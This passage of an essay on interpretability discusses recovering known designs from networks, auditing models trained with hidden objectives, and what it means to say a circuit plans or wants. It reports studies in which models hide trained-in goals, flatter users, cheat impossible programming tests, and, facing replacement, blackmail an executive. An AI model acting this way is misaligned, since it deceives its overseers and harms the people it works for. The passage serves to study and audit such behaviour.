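### Is a useful description enough?

Méloux and colleagues point out that a researcher may not need a unique explanation. A description that lets someone predict or control a network is good enough, even if another description would work as well. Physicists accept something similar in mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but make identical predictions. The trace and the count of correctly placed objects are also interchangeable descriptions of a network's scores, so it would be pointless to ask which one the network really uses.

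Treating descriptions as interchangeable is riskier when they agree only on the cases someone has tried. "It checks whether the list is nested" and "it compares the average number of opening brackets with a threshold" describe Gao and colleagues' circuit equally well on short lists, but only the second predicts that the model will fail on long ones. An engineer who had tested the model on short lists and settled for the first description would not have expected that failure.

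Accepting several descriptions also makes it harder to say what a part is for. Suppose a neuron in an XOR network detects that both inputs are true on one reading, and that only the first is true on another. If both readings pass every test, a researcher can use either to predict the output, but can't say which effect explains why training kept the neuron. A suppression experiment alone wouldn't settle this, because the researcher would first have to choose which effect to penalise.

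## How well does recovery work when a design is known to be there?

When researchers can't explain part of a trained network, their methods may be too weak, or the network may have no tidy design to find. It is hard to tell which, because they have no known correct answer to compare with theirs. Several groups have therefore tried recovery methods on systems whose design they already knew, so that if a method failed, the lack of a design couldn't be the reason.

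### A processor running video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles. Engineers understand the chip at every level, from adders and registers down to single transistors. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and intervene on any part. They had about as much access to the chip as researchers have to a neural network.

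One of the methods was the lesion experiment, the equivalent of ablation, in which neuroscientists damage part of a brain and see which abilities disappear. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and tried to start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. If the processor never drew a game's first frame, they counted that game as lost. Forcing on any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference.

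Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because it suggests that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, which any program may need. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses a certain operation before its first frame, breaking that operation will stop only Donkey Kong, but a fourth game might need it too. The chip was also on sale years before Donkey Kong came out, so its designers can't have meant any transistor for that game.

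The lesion results are correct. Each of these transistors has a causal-role function relative to the chip's ability to start Donkey Kong. But starting a game involves so many operations that a transistor's contribution to it reveals little about what the transistor does. Jonas and Kording think lesions could have been more informative if they had been able to make the processor repeat a single operation, such as the same addition, at every step. The harmless lesions are also hard to interpret, because the test covered only what happens before the first frame.

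Other methods found patterns that were real but not very helpful. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five they examined had no direct connection with it. A statistical summary of the activity of all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Someone who didn't already know how processors work would have learned little from this about how the chip computes.

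If these methods reveal little about a chip that people designed to be orderly, their failure on a neural network would be weak evidence that the network has no design. However, Jonas and Kording tested what they call the naive use of each method. Interpretability researchers usually choose a narrower task than starting a game, as Wang and colleagues did with their sentences about Mary and John. Jonas and Kording also say that a better theory would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Biggerstaff thought design recovery needed this kind of domain knowledge.

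### Programs written into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, made test cases that are closer to language models. Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as the layers between attention layers do. "Select" determines which positions each position attends to, and "aggregate" averages a value over those positions, so together they act as an attention head.

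A three-line program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. On the input "xacx" it works as follows:

| Line of the program | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | position 1 | positions 1–2 | positions 1–3 | positions 1–4 |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

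To compile this, Tracr gives every variable its own place in the list of numbers that the transformer keeps for each position. Here the list has 14 numbers, of which 12 hold the input and two start empty. One layer fills in whether the token is an x, and the attention layer after it fills in the fraction. The network's first layer, an attention layer, and its last, an ordinary layer, do nothing. Tracr includes them only because it builds layers in pairs, so an analyst wouldn't find a purpose for them in the program.

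Compiled networks are much tidier than learned ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable is stored in its own place, whereas learned networks seem to store many variables in overlapping combinations of numbers. A method could succeed on a compiled network just by exploiting this layout. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard such tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

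"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" also describes an attempt to make compiled networks more realistic by shortening the list of numbers passed between layers. Gradient descent learned the conversion between the original list and the shorter one, with all other weights fixed and a penalty for departing from the original activity at each layer. Six numbers were enough for the program that counts x's. A compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its activity and the original's was only about 0.8. The original has a separate place for each position an item might move to, while the compressed network seems to store the position as a single number. The written program therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though the training was limited and meant to preserve the original computation.

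### Circuits put in by training

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train networks to contain a known circuit instead of writing the weights directly. They assign each step of a program to a part of a transformer, such as an attention head. During training, they replace a part's activity with its activity on another input, as in the standard test of a proposed algorithm, and reward the network for changing its output as the program would. For example, a program might mark each x in its input and then compute the fraction of x's up to each position. If the input is "xacx" but the part that marks the x's receives its activity from "aacx", the marks become 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the fractions should change from 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 to 0, 0, 0 and 1/4.

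A network can pass all such tests while other parts also affect its output. To adapt an example from the paper, suppose one part is meant to compute $3x+2$, but a second part adds $x$ and a third subtracts it. Tests on the first part come out right because the other two cancel. If $x$ is 4, the output is 14. But if the second part is set to the activity it would have when $x$ is 10, the output becomes 14 + 10 − 4 = 20. Gupta and colleagues therefore also intervene on the parts that have no assigned step, and penalise any change in the output. Without this penalty, they got networks that passed every test on the assigned parts even though other parts still affected the output. Researchers who test a proposed circuit only by intervening on the parts they have named could also miss other parts that affect the output.

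The collection has 86 small transformers, one of which contains a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. In the paper's example, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the transformers to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked connections in the circuit above those outside it.

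A method called ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the other four methods tested. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from another method, subnetwork probing, about 74 per cent of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, hadn't shown a clear difference between these two methods. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an intervention from gradients, did poorly, but a refined version of it did not differ significantly from ACDC.

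Known circuits are therefore useful for choosing between methods, though this ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They trained each network until it passed every test, which left very small slopes and may have put methods that rely on slopes at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues also say that the circuits may not be entirely correct, because parts outside them affected the output when set to zero, instead of to their average or their activity on another input. Many researchers consider this kind of ablation unreliable, however. These methods also find only which connections matter, so one of them could get a perfect score on the counting network without indicating that the circuit calculates a fraction.

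### Translating trained networks into programs

Finding the program itself is harder. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) proposes training a network to translate weights back into RASP, using many pairs of programs and their Tracr-compiled weights. The translator would be trained only on compiled weights, so there is no particular reason to expect it to work on learned ones. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead work with small transformers that they trained in the ordinary way.

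Their method first rewrites the whole network as a program in a version of RASP. The translation is exact if a fixed rescaling can replace the network's normalisation layers, but the program can be enormous. For a four-layer network that had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes whatever it can without changing the network's answers much, and tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations from a library. For the four-layer network, this left three lines, which count the characters and favour the one with the highest count. The 56-line translation of a one-layer network shrank to an equivalent three-line program.

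Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if the program gives the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Earlier theory suggests that transformers can handle longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task, so the researchers expected to translate only the networks that did so. They had such networks for eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. Translation succeeded for all eight tasks and nine of the languages. They could not translate any of the networks that failed on longer inputs.

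On the task of copying a string with no repeated tokens, the method automatically recovered the usual two-step induction circuit. However, the researchers had used their knowledge of transformers to include the operations "same token" and "previous position" in its library, which made this circuit easier to express.

Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep. Like Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, it averages over the text so far. It then compares the surplus of opening brackets with the share of the text taken up by a single start marker, whereas their circuit uses a fixed threshold, which fails on long lists. With two unclosed brackets, the surplus is 0.2 and the marker's share is 0.1 among 10 tokens, and they are 0.05 and 0.025 among 40. The surplus is twice the marker's share in both cases, so the comparison doesn't depend on length. An engineer could give this as the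 reason for using the marker, although nobody compared the two methods when the network was learning.

Huang and colleagues could not translate the networks that break down on longer inputs, and they regard this as a discovery about those networks rather than a failure of the method. They have some grounds for this, because the method worked on other networks of similar size. But it also failed on five languages where the network did cope with longer inputs. With nested brackets, it worked for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not for 3, where the replacement for the normalisation layers failed. It would be strange if the network had learned a short program for each of these depths except 3. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a program for technical reasons like this, so a failed translation is evidence against a design only when researchers can rule such reasons out.

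They haven't tested the method on large language models. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program but might contain simple programs for particular tasks.

### Objectives that developers trained in

Developers can also train a network to have a certain aim without deciding how its weights will achieve it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes such an experiment from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, which are networks that score answers during training. For example, if a reward model scored answers with lists too highly, the language model would add lists whether or not they helped the user. The team also trained the language model not to reveal this objective. Other teams then tried to discover it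 using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to the Google DeepMind paper, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. One failure is weak evidence of how far the other teams could have got without the data. Still, the training data seem to have helped the successful teams much as old design documents help an engineer.

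Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model as the investigator. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter the user, for example, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from sample conversations that demonstrated it, and half from fictional reports that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest. The investigator could always chat with the model, and usually had one additional tool. An audit counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

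| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many raw texts, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Having the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Supplying the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to generate varied prompts, and none of them uses the network's internal activity. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than chatting. Tools that do use internal activity helped mainly with versions that had learned from reports and had the weaker training against confession. For those versions, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse.

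In some audits, the investigator had relevant internal evidence but didn't know what to make of it. One version had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gives the expected answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed activity connected with the format of programming contests, but the investigator failed at concept assignment, kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. For another version, trained to oppose AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful audits from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 by showing activity connected with that topic. Having the model continue raw texts succeeded in 15 of 16.

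That technique worked best on versions that had learned from reports, succeeding 86.6 per cent of the time after the weaker training against confession. This is probably because a model that has learned from reports about its own behaviour tends to write something similar when it continues a text. One version that had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, wrote messages from users who claimed to work there. In both cases, the investigator recovered traces of what the developers had written. With versions that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

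### Algorithms, dispositions and mechanisms

These experiments have different kinds of right answer. A researcher who recovers an algorithm from a compiled network can check it line by line against the program. An auditor recovers a disposition, or tendency to behave in a certain way, and can check it against the developers' description of what they trained for. That description doesn't mention any circuit, so an auditor can be completely right about the disposition without knowing how the network produces it. The same would be true of an auditor who inferred a company's published statement of intended behaviour from its model.

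When nobody specified a network's mechanism, as with the bracket program that Huang and colleagues recovered, researchers have no written specification to check their description against. They can test whether the description predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs and under interventions, but more than one description may pass those tests.

Success on compiled networks is only indirect evidence that a method can find learned mechanisms, because compiled networks contain the kind of algorithm people write, in the kind of layout a compiler produces. A method built to look for carrying could do very well on a compiled adding program and find nothing in a network that adds by representing numbers as points on circles. Failure is usually more informative. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find an accurate circuit in their small networks won't give faithful results in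 the most capable language models. But Lindner and colleagues point out that some methods might depend on features that learned networks have and compiled ones lack, in which case a method could fail on compiled networks and still work on learned ones.

Successful audits are indirect evidence for a different reason. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training in a single behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, so a behaviour that develops unplanned may be harder to find. The auditors also relied a good deal on the training data or on what the model reproduced of it. No training text described GPT-2's backup name movers, so nobody could have discovered them by having the model continue a document.

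## Is it legitimate to say that a circuit checks, plans or wants?

An auditor who finds that a model flatters its users can compare this description of the whole model with what the model writes. Researchers use similar words for parts of a network, saying, for example, that a circuit checks whether a list is nested or that a group of features plans a rhyme. People who check or plan something can usually also say what they are doing, notice when it goes wrong and try another way. A circuit may do only some of this, so these words can imply more than anyone has tested.

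### When is a pattern real?

To take the intentional stance towards a system is to assume that it believes what it ought to believe in its situation and does whatever would serve its aims if those beliefs were true. Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can still predict that it will take an undefended queen. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks what has to be true of the world for such predictions to succeed.

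He starts with a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If every row repeats ten black dots and ten white ones, the sender can state that rule instead. If noise has changed some of the dots, the sender can state the rule and list the exceptions. When a fraction $p$ of the dots has changed at random, the most efficient list takes about

$$900\left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

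bits. That is 73 bits for 1 per cent noise and 730 bits for 25 per cent. At 50 per cent it is 900, so the rule saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. People may also leave out the exceptions and accept some errors in return for a simpler rule.

His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. This rule predicts everything that happens on the grid. In principle, moving groups of cells could form a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict the grid's future by applying the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move. Working out the move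 takes far less computation, but the prediction may be wrong because the program may play badly.

On this criterion, an attribution is warranted when it lets people make predictions with less effort than a lower-level description would, or better predictions with the same effort. Dennett accepts that the lower-level description is more accurate for anyone who has the resources to use it. Most researchers studying a neural network do, because running the network gives its exact output. But each run covers only one input. A description such as "it plans its rhymes" is useful if people can use it to predict the results of many inputs and interventions before they try them.

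The criterion does exclude some patterns, such as those in astrology, which Dennett points out nobody has got rich by betting on. However, it allows two observers to attribute different beliefs to the same person, disagree about what she will do next, and be right equally often. He thinks that there may then be no further fact about which beliefs she really has. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes, and that Dennett avoids discussing exactly how the intentional level relates to more physical ones. This is a serious gap for interpretability, which mostly studies that relation.

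### Can a part do what the whole does?

A bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and Dennett thinks people can follow rules of thought in the same way. "It plans its rhymes" could therefore predict a model's poems very well even if no part of the model represents the coming rhyme. Fodor, whom Dennett opposes here, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern found in behavior also appears in brain structures. Researchers who say that a particular circuit plans are making a claim more like Fodor's, so they need evidence about the circuit as well as the poems.

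Some philosophers also describe the parts of a mind in psychological terms. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett proposed explaining a mind as a committee of agents, each less intelligent than the whole. Each agent is in turn explained as a committee of simpler ones, until the agents have so little to do that a machine could replace them. William Lycan developed this into a general theory of the mind, in which the difference between an agent and a mechanism is a matter of degree.

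One could say, for example, that Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing quotation marks remembers which mark opened the text. The circuit consists only of neurons that respond to quotation marks and an attention head that copies a signal from one of them. None of these parts remembers anything, so "remembers" is a harmless abbreviation for what they do together. If the explanation had ended with a neuron that understands quotation, it would have left that understanding unexplained.

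The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) that words like "decides" and "remembers" make sense only for whole creatures, just as a plane flies but its engines don't. People say someone is deciding when she hesitates, asks for advice or weighs up reasons, and no part of her brain can do any of these things. On this view, the claim that a brain region decides has no clear meaning, so no experiment could support it.

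Dennett replied that he had already distinguished persons from their parts in 1969. He thinks some brain processes are enough like guessing or deciding to justify stretching the words, and that this is a matter for experiments to settle. The reply is reasonable, since scientists often extend words in this way. But in making it, Dennett concedes that the word means less when applied to a part, and the researcher then has to say how much less. Applying the word to the whole model instead of the circuit wouldn't satisfy Bennett and Hacker either, since they would probably not count a language model as the right kind of creature.

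### Renaming the part

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers would call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND and then assume that the program understood something. As a test, he suggested that they call the loop G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding. He also thought that the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, would have caused less excitement under the name "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

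Biggerstaff also imagined replacing the names in a program, but to show how much a reader loses without them. The programmers who chose those names knew what the parts were for, so the names were evidence of the parts' purposes. In a trained network, every name comes from an analyst, so removing it loses only the analyst's interpretation. For example, "backup name mover" suggests that the head has a purpose, but the experiments on GPT-2 directly supported only "head that copies more after an ablation".

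### How Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes

The best-known claim that a language model plans comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model produces one token at a time, it could have written most of the second line freely and selected a rhyming word only at the end, which is what Lindsey and colleagues expected to find.

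To trace where "rabbit" came from, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable substitute for the model, with 30 million features in place of the model's neurons. Important features were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit", which later raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line. Because the substitute reproduces the model imperfectly, they treated this mechanism as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on the model itself.

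Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the last word of the line when done at the line break, but had no effect at any other position. Suppressing "rabbit" alone also changed the middle of the line, replacing "like", which leads up to a comparison with a rabbit, with a word that suited "habit". When they had the model rewrite the whole line after an intervention, the line's structure changed to fit the new ending.

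They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote about lighting the path of a lone white rabbit.

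Lindsey and colleagues found features for an upcoming rhyme in only about half of the poems they examined. Their substitute model may lack the right features for the other poems, or the original model may not always work this way. They also say their methods give a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are successes.

### Do other models do the same?

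Later studies looked for the same thing with simpler methods. *What's the plan?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that steering (adding something to a model's internal activity) can change the rhyme across many models. It also reports that steering can change a model's answer to a question, where the answer is a word such as "whale".

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a simple classifier could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, more reliably in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced parts of this activity to see whether the models used it. Only Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, depended on it. In its earlier layers, the word that sets the rhyme controls the ending, and the activity at the line break takes over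 around layer 30.

A model can contain information it doesn't use. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. The two studies also don't necessarily conflict, because a model may respond to a strong signal that researchers add at the line break even if it normally gets the rhyme from the earlier word. Evidence of planning therefore has to include intervening on what the model normally does, as well as injecting a signal.

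### What "plans" adds

Lindsey and colleagues could make their causal claims about the "rabbit" features without the word "plans". If they had called those features G0034, they could still have reported that G0034 becomes active at the line break, that changing it there changes the last word, and that the words in between change to fit the new ending.

The word "plans" does have some predictive value, however. Someone who thought of G0034 as a plan to end the line with "rabbit" would expect it to affect "like", several words earlier, and Lindsey and colleagues confirmed that it does. Someone who knew only that G0034 raises the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line would have no particular reason to expect this. "The line will lead up to this word" is also a short description that covers many poems, each of which would otherwise need its own causal analysis. By Dennett's criterion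 this favours "plans", though the 70 per cent figure counts only last words. To measure how well the rest of the line leads up to them, researchers could hide the last word and ask readers to guess it.

The word "forecasts" would fit the same evidence as "plans". The model learned mostly by predicting text that people had written. A feature that forecasts the word a poet intends to end a line with helps the model predict the middle of the line as well as the end. When the model writes its own poem, the forecast influences each word and so tends to come true.

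The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If either list doesn't match the basket, the shopper has to change the basket, but the detective has to change his list. Researchers could test G0034 similarly by forcing an unsuitable word into the middle of the line. If the features are a forecast, they should change to fit a different ending, whereas if they are more like a plan, the later words should still lead to "rabbit". People also give up plans, so the result would be a matter of degree.

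"Plans" also suggests more than the evidence supports. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, so the model may not have settled on either word. Yet a reader commenting on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post about the research, wrote that Claude "decides on the word that the line should end with" and then works out the rest. The same reader treats false reasoning about a sum as a special case of planning ahead, because there too the model seems to start from the ending. That may be right, but if the two mechanisms had neutral names, one would need to compare them before concluding this.

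The injected word "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". A person planning a line to rhyme would probably notice this and look for another word, but in the published examples the model leads up to "green" and loses the rhyme. The features seem to represent a word to end the line on, without any check on whether that word suits the poem. One could reasonably say that the circuit plans towards a word, but not that it is trying to rhyme.

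### Emotion vectors

The word "emotion" raises similar questions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for one emotion, $\bar h_e$, and subtracted the average for all the emotions, $\bar h$:

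$$v_e=\bar h_e-\bar h$$

Removing whatever also varied in neutral text left one vector for each emotion. These vectors respond to more than emotional words. Changing only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, from safe to dangerous, changed how active the vectors were.

Sofroniew and colleagues then added the vectors to the model's activations. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities. Adding the vector for "blissful" raised an activity's Elo rating, as used in chess, by an average of 212 points. If the model had previously chosen an activity over another half the time, it would now choose it about 77 per cent of the time.

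In another experiment, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant that learns that its company is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Small additions, of 5 per cent of the typical size of the activity, changed this considerably:

| Change to the model's activity | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
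| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

Strengthening the vector for "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks with impossible tests. It cheated in about 70 per cent of attempts, compared with about 5 per cent when the researchers suppressed the vector. Sometimes the model's text showed no sign of desperation.

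A neutral name for the vector would be "the direction typical of stories about desperate people". Adding it makes blackmail and cheating more likely. Calling it "desperate" makes these results easier to predict, because desperate people cut corners, whereas nothing in the vector's derivation involved programming. The everyday meanings of emotion words don't predict every result, though. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail. Adding a little "angry" increased it, but adding a lot made the model tell the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it.

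Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", by which they mean behaviour that resembles that of a person influenced by an emotion and that depends on internal representations of the emotion. They say this doesn't imply any experience. "Functional" here refers to a causal role. Showing that training kept the vectors because of their effect on the assistant would require experiments on training like those researchers have done with class-selective neurons. Sofroniew and colleagues found that, on neutral prompts, the vectors' activity in the finished model correlated at 0.83 with their activity in the model before it was trained as an assistant, which suggests that the model had already acquired most of this structure.

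An active vector also doesn't show that Claude is desperate. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including a user's or a fictional character's, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting state that belonged to the assistant. A person's desperation normally persists while she thinks about something else. The model can use information from earlier points in the text, which may partly substitute for a lasting state, but the experiments support the description "the concept of desperation is influencing this answer."

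The Luo Lab at Stanford commented on the study in *How emotions affect LLMs*, which suggests that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models. The paper considers it debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach anyone about those in brains. But a company could watch the vector for "desperate" as a warning of cheating even if the vector had nothing else in common with human desperation.

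### A workspace in a language model

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which takes the term "global workspace" from a scientific theory. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately and unconsciously, and people become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) list five properties of such information: people can report it, call it to mind deliberately, reason with it and use it for many different tasks, and it makes up only a small part of what the brain is processing.

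They began with the first property and looked for activity that disposes a model to say a particular word. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

which is how much a small change to the activity $h$ at position $t$ would change the activity in the final layer, at that position or a later one $t'$. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts. Suppose that one change raises the score of the word "done" by 2 in two different contexts, while another raises it by 4 in one and lowers it by 4 in the other. The average keeps the first and cancels the second, so it picks out a general readiness to say "done". Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting part of the model's activity the J-space.

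While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the J-space contained "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. With the J-space suppressed, models could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but they struggled with more complex reasoning.

"J-space" is as neutral a name as G0034, so it is easy to see what the word "workspace" adds. Gurnee and colleagues selected the J-space for its connection with speech, so we would expect the model to be able to report what is in it, but the other four properties are findings. The label "workspace" also led to the prediction that, if a model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to say something different when interrupted should change what it does when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone stopped it and asked it to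 reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, and removing the new representations from the J-space largely reversed the improvement. Someone who knew only how the J-space affects the next few words would have had little reason to try this.

Gurnee and colleagues describe limits to the comparison. A transformer has no clearly separate processors, and its J-space passes information forward through the layers, whereas the theory requires loops in the brain. They also can't say whether representations compete for a place in the J-space as sharply as they do in the brain. They take no position on whether any of this involves experience.

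Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, and its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding "a reportable subframe" in a band of the model's middle layers, a more modest phrase than "global workspace". But their title includes the word "conscious", which shows how easily the label leads to a question that Gurnee and colleagues had set aside. The report was still changing, partly in response to their queries, while they discussed it with one of the researchers, so the published version probably reflects some of their criticism.

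"Workspace" is in some ways a safer label than "desperate", because there is a written theory of what a workspace has to do, and readers can see which requirements the J-space meets. Everyday words don't come with such requirements, so the researchers have to supply them.

### What each label needs

The labels that researchers give to parts of a network differ in how much they claim, and so in the evidence they need.

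| Label | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | "It raises the probability of 'rabbit'" | Changing the part changes the output, including when researchers alter only activity that occurs in ordinary use |
| Functional | "It checks whether the list is nested" | The same, plus tests on cases where rival descriptions disagree, and a reason to treat some outcomes as errors |
| Planning | "It plans the ending" | A representation of the ending before the steps towards it, steps that change when the ending does, and a return to the ending after a disturbance |
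| Wanting | "It wants to avoid replacement" | Behaviour of the whole system that serves the same end by different means in many situations, even at some cost |

Saying that a circuit "checks" something claims more than that it causes an output, because it implies a standard that the circuit can fail to meet. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit fails on long lists. This is an error if the circuit's job is to check for nesting, but not if its job is to compare an average with a threshold, which it still does perfectly. Since the task is to write correct Python, there is good reason to call the failure an error. Saying that the circuit is there in order to check for nesting would also require evidence about why training produced it.

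Good evidence supports both a causal label and the functional label "represents a possible ending" for the rhyme features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features meet two of the three conditions for planning, so "plans" is acceptable if the researcher says what the word covers. In most of the models that Ma and Rui tested, even the causal label would be wrong for the activity at the line break.

"Wants" is not a suitable word for a circuit, because evidence of wanting concerns the whole system. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that beliefs and desires require internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have such representations, but leave open whether the models' behaviour is stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. Butlin's account would also require the system to have learned from the results of its own outputs.

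The blackmail experiment shows why a single striking answer isn't enough to establish that a model wants something. One of the altered models wrote that blackmail was its only chance to survive, but the unaltered model refrained from blackmail in 78 per cent of runs. The unaltered model might have wanted to survive and held back for other reasons, as people do, or it might have been continuing a story in which an assistant fights for its life. To tell which, researchers would have to see whether the model also protects itself in situations nothing like that story, and what it gives up to do so.

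The model that Anthropic trained to exploit the biases of reward models is a better candidate, because it learned to pursue that goal by various means. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "reward" and "bias" in the J-space of a model trained this way. Those words help show where the model represents that goal, but the model, not the J-space, pursues it.
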